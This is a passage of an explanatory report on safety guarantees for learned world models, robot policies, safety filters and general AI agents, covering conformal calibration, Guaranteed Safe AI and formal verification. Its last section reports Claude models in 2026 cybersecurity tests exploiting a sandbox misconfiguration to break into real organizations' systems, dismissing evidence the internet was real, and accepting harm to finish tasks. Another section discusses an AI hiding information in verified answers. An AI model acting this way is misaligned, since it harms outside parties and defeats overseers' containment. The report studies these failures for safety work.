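Conformal prediction can estimate an error bound from recordings. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) combines it with robust MPC and comes closest to rebuilding the guarantees of control theory for a learned world model. The world model is a small JEPA based on LeWorldModel. In the safety tests, its state consists of 5 or 12 latent numbers and their changes since the previous image.

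The researchers run the model on recorded transitions and calculate the error e, the actual next latent state minus the predicted one. They give each error a score

r = eᵀΣ⁻¹e

where Σ is a matrix that describes how large the errors usually are in each direction. An error therefore scores higher in a direction in which the model is usually accurate.

For n recorded scores and a bound that may fail with probability at most δ, the researchers sort the scores in ascending order and let q be the score in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. The same method set the cart's safety margin from 99 test runs. The next transition's score exceeds q with probability at most δ, provided that the transition is *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, meaning that all n + 1 were equally likely to come in any order.

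All errors with r ≤ q form an ellipsoid around the prediction, called the *calibrated error set*. The argument holds even if the model is inaccurate, but the ellipsoid is then large.

A small classifier judges whether a latent state violates the task's constraint, and it can be wrong too. The researchers collect images of violations that the classifier did not train on and measure how high it mistakenly scores them. They then set a threshold η so that a new image of a violation has only a small, chosen probability of scoring above it.

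### From error sets to a safe plan

The planner uses *system level synthesis* (SLS), a method related to tube MPC. It chooses the planned states and actions together with the corrections the controller will make after each error. It then uses these to calculate a *reachable tube*, a set of possible latent states for each step.

The planner accepts a plan only if the classifier's score exceeds η by at least the largest drop that a deviation within the tube could cause, and the whole tube stays inside an *in-domain* region. This region is an ellipsoid that contains about 90 percent of the calibration states, so it keeps the planner near states for which the error set is based on data.

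The theorem covers a plan of T steps. If the researchers calibrate each step with a failure probability of δ/T, then the real latent states stay in the tube throughout the plan with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof is short. The chance that at least one of the T errors is too large is no more than the sum of their separate chances, which is δ. If none is too large, the tube contains the real states by construction. The theorem assumes that

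- at each step, the error's score is exchangeable with the calibration scores
- the error sets in the plan cover the error sets at the states the robot really visits
- the controller keeps the system in the tube for every error in those sets, under a linear approximation of the learned dynamics.

Nath and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. A two-joint arm had to keep one joint out of a band of angles, a gripper had to carry a cube without rising above 9 centimeters, and two arms had to move a rope over an obstacle. The table shows the percentage of trials without a violation. The researchers ran all the competing methods themselves.

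| Method | Two-joint arm | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Constraints without a tube | 100 | 25 | 78 |
| Same, with the in-domain region | 100 | 31 | 69 |
| Latent safety filter | 100 | 0 | 37 |
| No constraints | 0 | 0 | 54 |

The tube made a large difference on the cube and rope tasks and only slightly reduced success. With it, the arms brought the rope to its goal in 89 percent of trials, compared with 92 percent for the versions without a tube. The comparison with the latent safety filter is less convincing, because on the rope task that filter did worse than no filter. That result may be due more to how the filter was trained for this test than to the method.

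Each task had 35 trials, and zero failures in 35 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of 8 percent. The theorem adds little reassurance for the rope task, because the researchers set the allowed failure probability there at 0.4. Even if this figure covers a whole plan and not a single step, up to 40 percent of plans could leave the tube without contradicting the theorem. The tests on real robot arms used only the planner without safety constraints.

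### When the planner chooses the states

Exchangeability is the hardest assumption to defend, because the calibration transitions come from recordings, while the planner chooses actions for their low predicted cost.

Suppose the gripper slips in 1 percent of the recorded transitions, and the model's error exceeds q only in those. The bound then holds for 99 percent of transitions like the recorded ones. But if the model wrongly predicts that the slippery grip is a shortcut, the planner will choose it repeatedly, and the error may exceed q nearly every time. Restricting the planner to the in-domain region doesn't prevent this, because the recordings include the slips.

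Nath and colleagues acknowledge that the region only limits which states the planner visits, and that the guarantee still assumes exchangeability. They try to support this assumption by calibrating on recordings with varied starting states and goals. They describe the calibration transitions as held out, but also say they come from the same expert recordings used to train the models. Any overlap between the calibration and training transitions would make the measured errors smaller than the errors on new data, and q would be too low.

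In an earlier paper that shares two of its authors, Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, warn that exchangeability may fail when conditions shift between calibration and use. Their *weighted* conformal prediction relies more on calibration data close to the planned state and action. Its guarantee is

probability that the bound holds ≥ 1 − δ − (penalty for the shift)

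With δ at 5 percent and a penalty of 10 percentage points, the bound would hold at least 85 percent of the time. But the penalty depends on how the model's errors are distributed at the states the planner will visit, and engineers don't know that distribution in advance.

A robot can also measure the model's error as it works. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes a filter that compares each predicted latent state with the one it infers from the next image. The filter widens its error set when the predictions get worse, then scores a proposed action by the lowest V in that set. In one simulation, a car entered a slippery zone that made it go 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. A filter based on disagreement among several predictors failed to prevent a crash because the predictors still agreed. Cao and Bansal's filter avoided the crash. On a real arm with delayed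 camera images, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative.

Their theorem limits how often the error exceeds the filter's bound. With the settings for their simulated arm, the error could still exceed it on 30 percent of the steps in a very long run, possibly when the arm is next to something fragile. Cao and Bansal state that the method has no formal safety guarantee. They add that the filter can break exchangeability if its recovery actions are missing from the calibration data.

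Very wide error sets include latent states that could never occur. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) reports that filters trained against such states can become overly pessimistic, so its method limits the errors to a calibrated set of plausible ones.

### A good average can hide a bad filter

A filter's conformal bound can hold on average while the filter fails badly on one kind of hazard. Mootz and colleagues simulated a ball in a maze with fixed walls and one block, which stood in a different place each time. They calibrated a filter to accept about 2 percent of hazardous actions. It accepted 1.8 percent of them overall, but 15.3 percent of those in which the block caused the hazard.

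The world model's encoder had dropped the block from the latent state, although the block was visible in the images. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter gave the same result for both scenes in every pair. It met its overall target by rejecting 30 percent of safe actions.

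A separate encoder trained only on safety labels worked much better. Its filter accepted 2.9 percent of the block hazards and refused 16 percent of safe actions. With a similar filter on this encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter, and the share of runs that ended in contact with a wall or the block fell from 48 to 7 percent. Runs can fail more than 2 percent of the time because the bound applies to a single hazardous action, and a run may contain several. The researchers also calibrated the filter on random actions, and they leave extending it to a planner's own actions for future work.

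### What the tube leaves out

The tube relies on a linear approximation of the learned dynamics around the plan. Suppose the next state is s² and the plan passes through s = 1. The approximation is 1 + 2(s − 1). At s = 1.1 it gives 1.2 instead of 1.21, and at s = 1.5 it gives 2 instead of 2.25. Making the tube five times as wide makes this error 25 times as large.

The calibrated error set doesn't cover linearization error, because it measures the gap between the learned network and reality, not between the network and its linear approximation. Srinivasan and colleagues describe versions of SLS that tighten the constraints to allow for linearization error. Nath and colleagues' constraints don't include this allowance. To save time, their solver also improves each plan only once per step instead of continuing until the plan converges.

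The theorem is about latent states, so its link to real safety depends on the classifier and the labels on its training images. In Nath and colleagues' simulator tests, a rule such as "gripper above 9 centimeters" supplied the labels. For the bag of candy, people labeled images by hand. Calibration measures how often the classifier disagrees with the labels, so it can't reveal a hazard that the labelers missed or the camera couldn't see. If the labelers had marked utility poles as harmless, a well-calibrated filter would let a car hit one.

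The guarantee also covers only one plan, which in these tests was 5 or 10 steps long. The planner has no terminal set, so nothing ensures it will find another safe plan at the next step. Srinivasan and colleagues give a separate, weaker probability for repeated planning.

### How much data a strict guarantee needs

With n calibration scores, conformal prediction can't guarantee a failure probability below 1/(n + 1), because the next score could be higher than all of them. If the allowed failure probability per step is δ, engineers therefore need at least 1/δ − 1 calibration transitions.

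| Allowed failure probability | Number of steps | Allowed per step | Transitions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 0.5% | 199 |
| 1% | 20 | 0.05% | 1,999 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 1 in a billion | about 1 billion |

Nath and colleagues used 49,400 transitions to set the cube task's error bound. For 10-step plans, the strictest bound this much data could support is one failed plan in about 4,900. The planner takes 0.36 seconds per plan, so a robot would make that many plans in half an hour. Leaving the tube doesn't always cause an accident, but this guarantee falls far short of the reliability people expect of a machine that works beside them all day.

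A billion transitions is a lot for a laboratory but not for a large company. At 20 transitions per second, 1,000 robots could record them in 14 hours. But successive moments in a recording are closely related. If only one transition from each five-second recording counted, the fleet would need about two months. The robots would also have to record the transitions under the conditions in which they will work, with the planner choosing the actions. Engineers would have to recalibrate the world model each time they retrained it.

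## What does a planner add to a trained policy with a safety filter?

A safety filter works the same way whatever proposes the actions, so a robot doesn't need to plan its task to get the filter's guarantee.

A filtered policy still needs a world model, because the filter must predict whether an action would take the system out of the safe set. But the filter's model can be much simpler than a planner's. To keep a kitchen robot from hitting people, the filter must predict where the people will be and how quickly the robot can stop. A planner for the same robot must also predict what happens to an egg when the robot cracks it. Engineers have a better chance of bounding the simpler model's error, so the argument for planning has to depend on other benefits.

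### Conflicts between the task and the filter

Suppose a robot's hand has to move 1 meter to reach a cup, and a vase stands exactly halfway. A policy trained without the filter keeps commanding the hand to move straight ahead. The filter makes the smallest safe change to that command, which is to slow down, so the hand stops in front of the vase and never reaches the cup. A planner with the same constraint compares whole paths, so it can guide the hand around the vase. Passing about 10 centimeters to one side makes the path only 2 percent longer.

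Filters can also make a machine jerk back and forth. Wabersich and colleagues simulated a pendulum whose controller kept pushing it toward its limits. A simple filter that switched to a backup controller at the edge of the safe set kept the pendulum safe, but the motor command jumped rapidly between the two controllers' outputs. CBF filters act more smoothly, though even LatentCBF stalled in a fifth of its trials with the bag of candy.

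Conflicts between the policy and the filter do more harm in long tasks. Many current robots use a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a trained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) reports that when a robot must pass the same obstacles repeatedly, the filter's corrections add up and push the VLA into situations unlike its training data.

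Such a policy generates a short sequence of actions at once. The paper's remedy is to adjust this sequence while the network is still generating it, which spreads small corrections over the whole approach to an obstacle. In one task, a robot had to place a bowl beyond an obstacle. The success rate was 100 percent with this method, compared with 80 percent with AEGIS, a filter that corrects finished actions. *OmniGuide* (2026) describes a similar method that greatly increased the share of simulated trials without collisions and slightly increased task success, although the simulator supplied the exact positions of objects.

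A policy can therefore get some of a planner's foresight without a full search. A planner with a short horizon has little foresight. V-JEPA 2 planned only one step ahead in its timed comparison, so it could have stopped in front of the vase too.

### Changing the rules or the task

An engineer could give the first section's planner a new minimum distance from the wall by changing one number, while the policy needed retraining. A filter removes most of this difference, because engineers can change its constraint without retraining the policy. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a CBF filter that tracks objects around the robot and updates its constraints as they move, without any retraining of the VLA. Filters that fix their constraints at the start of a task fail when objects move.

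Planners have a clearer advantage when the task changes. Zhao, Guan and Li (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing*, switched their planner between three cost functions by changing one line of code. They note that policies trained to race drones tend to fit one track. But a VLA can accept a new task as a written instruction, so this advantage is smaller for general-purpose robots than for racing drones.

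### Tracing an error to its source

When the cart hits the wall, the planner's log can help engineers find the fault. If the planner predicted that the cart would stop 40 centimeters short, the world model or a sensor was wrong. If it predicted the collision and went ahead, a constraint was missing or a penalty was too small. A filter can keep a similar log, but engineers can't tell from it why the policy was driving toward the wall.

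*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an online essay, argues that LeCun's architecture is much easier to interpret than a trained policy because it predicts the states its plans would produce. If people can decode those states, they can reject a plan that would lead to catastrophe before the system acts. One commenter objected that the world model would still be "a big old pile of vectors." The author replied that decoding a predicted state may be hard, but it should be much easier than working out a policy's aims from its internal activity.

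The reply is reasonable, but it applies only to information in the latent state, and LeWorldModel's latent states revealed little about the gripper's rotation.

The essay also expresses doubt that the modules would stay separate if developers trained them together. Suppose developers train a delivery robot's world model to make deliveries faster as well as to predict accurately. The model might learn to predict crashes on routes that are merely slow, because that would steer the planner toward faster ones. The world model would then be making some of the decisions, and its predictions would be a poor basis for safety checks. LeWorldModel avoids this because its training objective includes no task cost. LeCun's configurator, which adjusts all the other modules, would be harder to train separately.

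Cleanly separating the parts doesn't make the whole system predictable. The essay compares the architecture to a self-driving car. Engineers can understand and debug the car's parts separately, but they still need to do an enormous amount of testing to see how the parts interact. Waymo's trouble with school buses came from such an interaction, in which new predictions exposed an old mistake in the priorities.

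### A race between a policy and two planners

If planning made machines perform worse, these benefits might not be worth having. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, tested this with small drones that had to fly through seven gates as fast as possible. They compared three controllers:

- **Trajectory tracking** calculates the fastest possible lap in advance, which takes hours, then uses MPC to follow it.
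- **Contouring control** uses MPC to get as far as possible along a reference path while staying close to it.
- **The policy** learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator. It earned reward for getting closer to the next gate and lost 10 points for a collision.

The planners and the policy's simulator used the same simple model of the drone. The researchers randomly varied the simulated thrust and air resistance while training the policy. They then tested all three controllers from 50 starting positions in the simple simulator and a more realistic one, and on a real drone. The table shows the average lap time and the success rate.

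| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The planned lap used all the available thrust, so the drone had none left for corrections. Earlier researchers had made both planners reliable on real drones by flying more slowly. Laps then took 6.12 seconds with trajectory tracking, 14 percent longer than with the policy, and 5.8 seconds with contouring control, 8 percent longer.

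Song and colleagues then looked for the cause of the policy's advantage. They first trained a policy to follow the planned lap, which was also MPC's objective. It followed the lap less closely than MPC did, so better optimization does not explain the advantage. They also trained two policies without the random variations, one to follow the planned lap and one to make progress toward the gates. In the realistic simulator, only the policy trained to make progress got through all the gates.

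"Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing: Optimal Control versus Reinforcement Learning" concludes that reinforcement learning won because "it optimizes a better objective." Getting closer to the next gate is a sensible goal wherever the drone is, but a planned lap is a bad guide once the drone has fallen behind schedule.

### How the planners caught up

The experiment did not test a planner with the policy's objective, which is to maximize progress toward the gates. The usual solvers need a smooth cost, but the progress cost jumps when the drone passes a gate and the next becomes the target. Zhao, Guan and Li's planner avoids this problem by sampling action sequences. In simulations and real flights, it performed about as well as planners that follow a reference, or better. A planner can therefore use the policy's objective, although this planner enforces the drone's limits only through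 penalties.

The objective may not fully explain why MPC struggles in races. According to *Race to Recovery* (2026), the first policy to achieve superhuman lap times in the racing simulator Gran Turismo had essentially the same objective as contouring control. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) gives two other reasons. MPC needs an accurate model of the drone, which is hard to get for violent maneuvers, and it needs so much computation that it can plan only a short way ahead.

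In *MPCC++*, Krinner, Romero and colleagues (2024) improved contouring control enough to match the best policy's lap times. Earlier versions included the gates in the cost, so the planner could trade safe passage for speed. The new version has a hard constraint that keeps the drone's planned path inside a tunnel, which narrows at each gate and widens in between. A racing drone can't end every plan at rest, so its plans end on a lap it is known to be able to repeat. The researchers use this terminal set to prove recursive feasibility.

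Their drone flew at more than 80 kilometers per hour without hitting a gate in simulated and real tests. These results can't be attributed to the hard constraint alone, because the researchers also added a learned correction to the drone model and tuned the controller automatically for lap time.

Experts still disagree about which approach is ahead. *Race to Recovery* calls reinforcement learning the strongest demonstrated approach for vehicles at the limit of control. *Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (Zhao, Schlueter and colleagues, 2025) says that contouring control and MPCC++ are more consistent than reinforcement learning over repeated real flights, at similar lap times.

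Adding a filter would remove part of the policy's advantage, because the policy needs no accurate drone model in flight and a filter does. With a rough model, the filter would need wide safety margins and would slow the drone well before the true limit. Racing therefore gives little reason to prefer a filtered policy to a planner with hard constraints. It does show that an unfiltered policy can be more reliable in practice than a planner whose proof is about an inaccurate model.

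Engineers can also build a planner into a trained policy. *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* (2023) describes a policy whose last layer is a small MPC planner. A neural network sets the planner's cost function, and reinforcement learning trains the whole system. The combined system performed better than a network alone in unfamiliar situations and when the dynamics changed.

### What surrounds trained robots now

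General-purpose robots have mostly relied on trained policies. In November 2026, Google DeepMind introduced a new vision-language-action (VLA) model. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it the company's most capable VLA. According to Google DeepMind's product page for *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, one trained model can control anything from a tabletop robot to a full humanoid.

The company recommends several layers of protection around such models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the documentation for a VLA released that July, lists three:

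- a reasoning model that judges whether a task is safe
- low-level controllers for balance, force and collision-free motion planning
- safety mechanisms built into the particular robot's hardware.

So even a robot run by a trained policy may have a planner underneath it, with the narrow job of avoiding collisions.

The reasoning model is the least dependable layer. Parada (2026) says in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the July version can detect people nearby and safely stop the robot if someone comes too close. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which discusses an earlier version, warns that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system."

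*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) found that every model tested violated at least 30 percent of constraints when it had to consider the robot's limitations, physics and images together. Those models are now old, but newer ones also accept dangerous orders. In September 2026, the RoboHarm benchmark put three AI models in control of real robot arms and gave them hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task.

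Google DeepMind compares its layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. If three layers each miss one hazard in ten and their errors are independent, only one hazard in a thousand gets through all three. But the reasoning model and the VLA may use the same camera. If a cupboard door hides a child from that camera, both may miss the child, leaving only the hardware layer to prevent an injury. A planner that used the same camera would have the same blind spot, so it would need the hardware layer just as much.

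### Training a policy to imitate the planner

LeCun's architecture can also turn into a trained policy. Searching for a plan takes time, and V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds for each action. *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* explains that LeCun proposes training a policy network to imitate the planner's action sequences. The network could then act almost at once or suggest good starting points for the search.

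The policy learns to copy the planner's actions, but it doesn't contain the constraints that produced them. Suppose a cart is moving toward a wall at 4 meters per second and can brake at up to 5 meters per second squared. The planner always starts full braking 1.6 meters from the wall, which is just enough distance to stop. If the policy copies this with an error of 10 centimeters and brakes at 1.5 meters, the cart hits the wall at 1 meter per second. The training data may contain no example of a cart moving at 4 meters per second 1.5 meters from the wall, because the planner always brakes earlier.

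Imitation can also fail when the planner has two good options. If the planner passes a pillar equally often on the left and the right, a policy trained to minimize average squared error will steer into the pillar.

If the network is small and the dynamics are known, engineers can restore the guarantee by verifying the policy. They can also run the policy's proposed actions through a plan checker like the one for MPC. If a proposal fails, the system can search for a better plan or continue with the last plan that passed.

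The planner is still useful for training the policy. A policy that has learned from plans within the constraints should need fewer corrections than one that has learned only to finish the task. But when the system acts quickly, its guarantee comes from the checker, the world model and the stored plan, and engineers could add the same three to a policy trained without a planner.

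## Do the guarantees extend to general-purpose AI agents?

A checker for the cart's plans only has to track a distance and a speed. An AI agent may answer a company's email, edit its software and negotiate with its suppliers. These actions change things that no sensor measures, such as what a customer believes. The theorems about safe sets don't require a physical state, so in principle they apply to this agent too, but someone first has to define its state, dynamics and safe set.

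### Shopping, driving and giving advice

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents built on language models. The state is the true condition of the world, including facts such as the user's bank balance. The agent sees only a text description of the state, such as the contents of a web page, and its action is a piece of text. The dynamics cover everything that follows from that text, including how a computer carries out a command or how a person responds to advice. People define failure by outcomes, not by the agent's words, using a margin that is negative when something has gone wrong.

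In one simulated task, an agent had to bring a shopping basket under a budget of $50 before checkout and could remove at most five items. Suppose the basket holds items costing $30, $20, $15, $15, $10 and $10, and the agent can still remove two. Removing the two most expensive items leaves exactly $50. If the agent starts with a $10 item, it can get the total down only to $60, so it is bound to fail even though checkout is still to come. A valid barrier is

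h = 50 − (lowest total the agent can still reach)

Removing the most expensive item leaves h unchanged, just as full braking did for the cart on its track.

An engineer could program this filter in a few lines and prove that it works. Pandya and colleagues wanted a method for tasks without such a formula, so they trained a small language model, ReGuard, by trial and error to estimate the value function from text. ReGuard met the budget from seven of eight starting baskets, as did GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. Without this training, the same small model met it from five.

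In another task, the agent steered a simulated car past obstacles by answering multiple-choice questions. The table shows the results when each system chose every action.

| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that knows the exact positions | 85% | 13% |
| ReGuard | 77% | 19% |
| Small model trained on another language model's safety judgments | 44% | 56% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 40% | 59% |
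| GPT-4o | 32% | 68% |

The general models are old, and newer ones would probably do better. Comparing the two small models is more informative, because one was trained on what happened to the car and the other on a language model's assessment of each action.

In a third task, the agent could only give advice. Another language model played a driver, who read the advice and decided how to steer. ReGuard advised the driver when the driver's intended action looked dangerous. The share of safe arrivals rose from 45 to 64 percent with an ordinary driver, and from 26 to 42 percent with one who listened only to urgent advice. For the second driver, ReGuard stressed the danger and wrote its instruction in capitals.

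The researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering action each time, so it only had to find persuasive words. The margin measured only the distance to obstacles and the road's edge, so a false warning that worked would have scored as well as a true one.

These results are far from a guarantee. ReGuard's value function is a trained network, like those in the latent safety filters for robots. ReGuard flagged as unsafe only 56 percent of the actions that left the car in a state from which ReGuard's own recovery policy failed. Training also needs a simulator that reliably reports the consequences of each action, and Pandya and colleagues note that many kinds of agent don't have one.

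### Stopping is not always safe

Most guardrails for language models classify text and block it if it looks harmful. Pandya and colleagues trained a monitor of this kind for the driving task. It ended the simulation when it predicted that the next action would cause a crash, an option a real car doesn't have. Agents with the monitor reached their goal no more often than agents without it. Adding a good recovery policy hardly helped, because the monitor evaluated only the next action and often flagged a crash too late to avoid it.

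Some office work has an equivalent of braking in time. Suppose an agent is tidying a company's files and may delete a file only if a protected backup holds an identical copy. If every file is recoverable now, and every allowed action keeps them all recoverable, then every file will stay recoverable. This property is called forward invariance, and it holds no matter how poor the agent's judgment is.

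Email has no such rule, because an agent can't undo a message once someone has read it. Stopping can also do harm. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave the company with two incomplete copies.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a framework for any AI system, including very capable ones. ARIA, the UK government research agency where Dalrymple worked, set up a program called Safeguarded AI to develop the idea. The framework has three parts:

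- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A **safety specification** describes which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof or a probability bound showing that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives a few of the levels.

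| Part | A low level | A middle level | The highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
| Specification | 2: rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 4: logical rules in which neural networks recognize some of the concepts | 7: everything people want, in all contexts |
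| Verifier | 1: improvised tests | 6: a calculation that would cover every case if it ran forever | 10: a proven bound on the failure probability, with a proof short enough for people to check |

They consider a verifier at level 8 or above necessary for strong guarantees. The cart's proof would reach level 10, while LeCun's learned world models would be at level 1. A high level in one part can't make up for a low level in another, because even a perfect proof about a black-box simulator applies only to that simulator.

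They argue against relying on tests because testers may miss the failures that matter. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Their argument also includes a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the rate to under 0.4 percent per decade.

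The framework's world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, which is a hard requirement to meet. Suppose the model has up to a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong at each step. A proof that a 1,000-step plan is safe then guarantees only a 37 percent chance that it is safe in reality, by the same formula that LeCun uses against LLMs. An agent that works for hours can easily take that many steps.

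People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could include a set of possible behaviors for each person, and the verifier would check the plan against all of them. This resembles assuming the worst about pedestrians. Suppose an agent emails an accountant about an invoice. The agent can't prove that any email is safe if the set includes every mistake an accountant could make, but leaving out the unlikely mistakes makes the proof depend on a prediction that the accountant won't make them.

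Writing the specification is no easier. Designers can replace "harm" with something measurable, but a search for plans that score well on that measure may still find harmful ones, as Byrnes argued about learned costs.

### The critics and the reply

Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds are two prominent critics of this approach. An online post by one of its supporters, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies to both.

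Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too big for verification tools. This would rule out a verifier that had to analyze the network, but the framework also allows one that checks only the AI's output, as a plan checker does.

A harder objection to answer is that the framework only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people put that effort into studying specific threats directly. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers could prove that the onboard software was free of certain bugs but had no proof that the craft would land.

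The post answers that a model can be true without being exact. For example, predicting only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be enough for a proof, and a monitor can switch to a backup controller if it rises higher. Engineers used this approach for the cart when they assumed a range of braking strengths. They could measure the brakes, but nobody has a comparable way to determine the range of things a stranger might do after reading a message.

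Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to endanger humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because finding one plan that works takes less knowledge than ruling out every way a plan could do harm. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can audit.

Dickson expects guarantees to cover short periods at best. The post says this may be true and describes a design that could still work. Like the filters on the F-16, the design relies on a backup, and the verifier only has to look about two steps ahead to check that the backup could still take over safely. But an agent that has just sent a confidential file to a competitor has no comparable way to recover.

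The two sides disagree sharply about machines that make DNA. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proving a sequence safe for humans would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The post proposes proving only that a virus's proteins can't get it into a human cell, and acknowledges that this test would also reject some helpful gene therapies. This narrower property is much easier to define, but a sequence could still be dangerous in ways the proof doesn't cover.

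Critics also worry that a very capable AI could hide harmful information in answers that pass every check. If 1,024 answers are acceptable, the AI's choice among them can carry 10 bits. The post suggests demanding a proof that only one answer is acceptable, so that the AI can only give that answer or decline. This could work for some mathematical questions, but a useful computer program can be written in countless ways, so the verifier could only limit the AI's choice.

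Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people would use only verified tools. Explicit software can't match machine learning at the tasks it does best, and anyone can turn a tool into an agent with a simple loop that prompts it for the next action and carries that action out.

The post describes two poor fits for the approach: chatbots, because language is too open for a formal definition of safety, and problems that depend on what particular people do. Electrical grids, supply chains and critical software are better candidates, and many narrow applications might together cover a wide range of uses. But each guarantee would apply only to one application, and a general-purpose agent that moved between them would need a new model and specification for each.

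### Bengio's bound on the probability of harm

Yoshua Bengio, a coauthor of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposes a guardrail that accounts for uncertainty in the world model. The AI considers many theories of how the world works, each weighted by its probability given the data. It uses them to bound the probability that an action will cause harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if the bound is too high.

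Suppose an agent wants to delete an old customer database. Theory A, with a weight of 98 percent, is that nobody uses the database, so deleting it would be harmless. Theory B, with a weight of 2 percent, is that the billing system needs it once a month, so deleting it would certainly do harm. A planner that relies on the most likely theory deletes the database. Averaging the theories by weight gives a 2 percent probability of harm. A stricter guardrail might use the worst theory with a weight above 1 percent, which is B, and block the deletion until the agent had checked with the billing department.

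The weighted average limits the real danger only if the true theory already has a substantial weight. If that weight is w, then

real probability of harm ≤ average / w

If the average probability is 2 percent and the true theory has a weight w of 50 percent, the real probability is at most 4 percent. If B is the true theory, w is 2 percent and the bound is 100 percent, which is useless. More data usually increases the true theory's weight, but only if that theory was among the candidates from the start.

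Computers can't list and weigh every theory about a complicated world. Dalrymple and colleagues describe training a neural network to sample theories in proportion to their weights, which should become more accurate with more computation. Any finite sample might miss theory B, so a guarantee that holds only with unlimited computation corresponds to a verifier at level 6. The guardrail also needs a definition of harm, and Bengio's method faces the same difficulty as the others in providing one.

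### Proofs about software

Guarantees are easier to get when the system engineers model is a computer program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Experts used to need years to produce proofs like these.

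For a running program, the state is the contents of the computer's memory and processor. The dynamics are the effects of the processor's instructions, which the chip's designers defined, so nobody has to learn them from data. Failure can be defined precisely, for example as a crash.

Suppose a program copies n bytes into a space that holds 100. It first checks that n is at most 100, then writes to positions 0, 1, 2 and so on, stopping before position n. Every write goes to a position below 100, whatever the bytes contain. The proof of this has the same form as a proof about a safe set.

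Claude's proofs were based on *fuzz tests*, which try to crash a library by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these test programs and rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks for specified inputs under 64 megabytes. A file of that size has about 500 million bits, so testing could only ever try a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

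The proofs assume that the computer behaves like a particular model of Linux running on RISC-V, an open processor design. Real hardware can depart from that model, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting its physical weaknesses. A library can also return a wrong answer without crashing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, choosing the right specification and model becomes the bottleneck.

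Even the tools for writing proofs include software that people have to trust. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzz tests of a compression program verified in the language Lean. The tests exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the code that the program needs in order to run.

Proofs about software could help contain an agent that nobody can model. If engineers want to keep an agent off the internet, they can try to prove that its sandbox will never pass on a message, whatever the agent does and however capable it is. But the proof would assume that the staff had installed and configured the sandbox correctly.

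### Agents that acted on real systems

That assumption failed in several cybersecurity tests in 2026. According to the test instructions, the Claude models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In four incidents that Anthropic has analyzed, models broke into the systems of real organizations while trying to complete their exercises.

LeCun blames leaky sandboxes for the year's incidents and, Forlini reports, called the incidents "totally preventable." Anthropic partly agrees. It believes its incidents would not have occurred if the isolation had worked, and in July it described them as closer to operational failures. None of the instructions specified which systems were off limits, which also fits LeCun's view that such agents do what people ask.

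After a fuller investigation, however, Anthropic concluded that the models had also behaved badly. They tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real, and they were willing to do harm to finish a task. The researchers reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence to see what would change the models' behavior:

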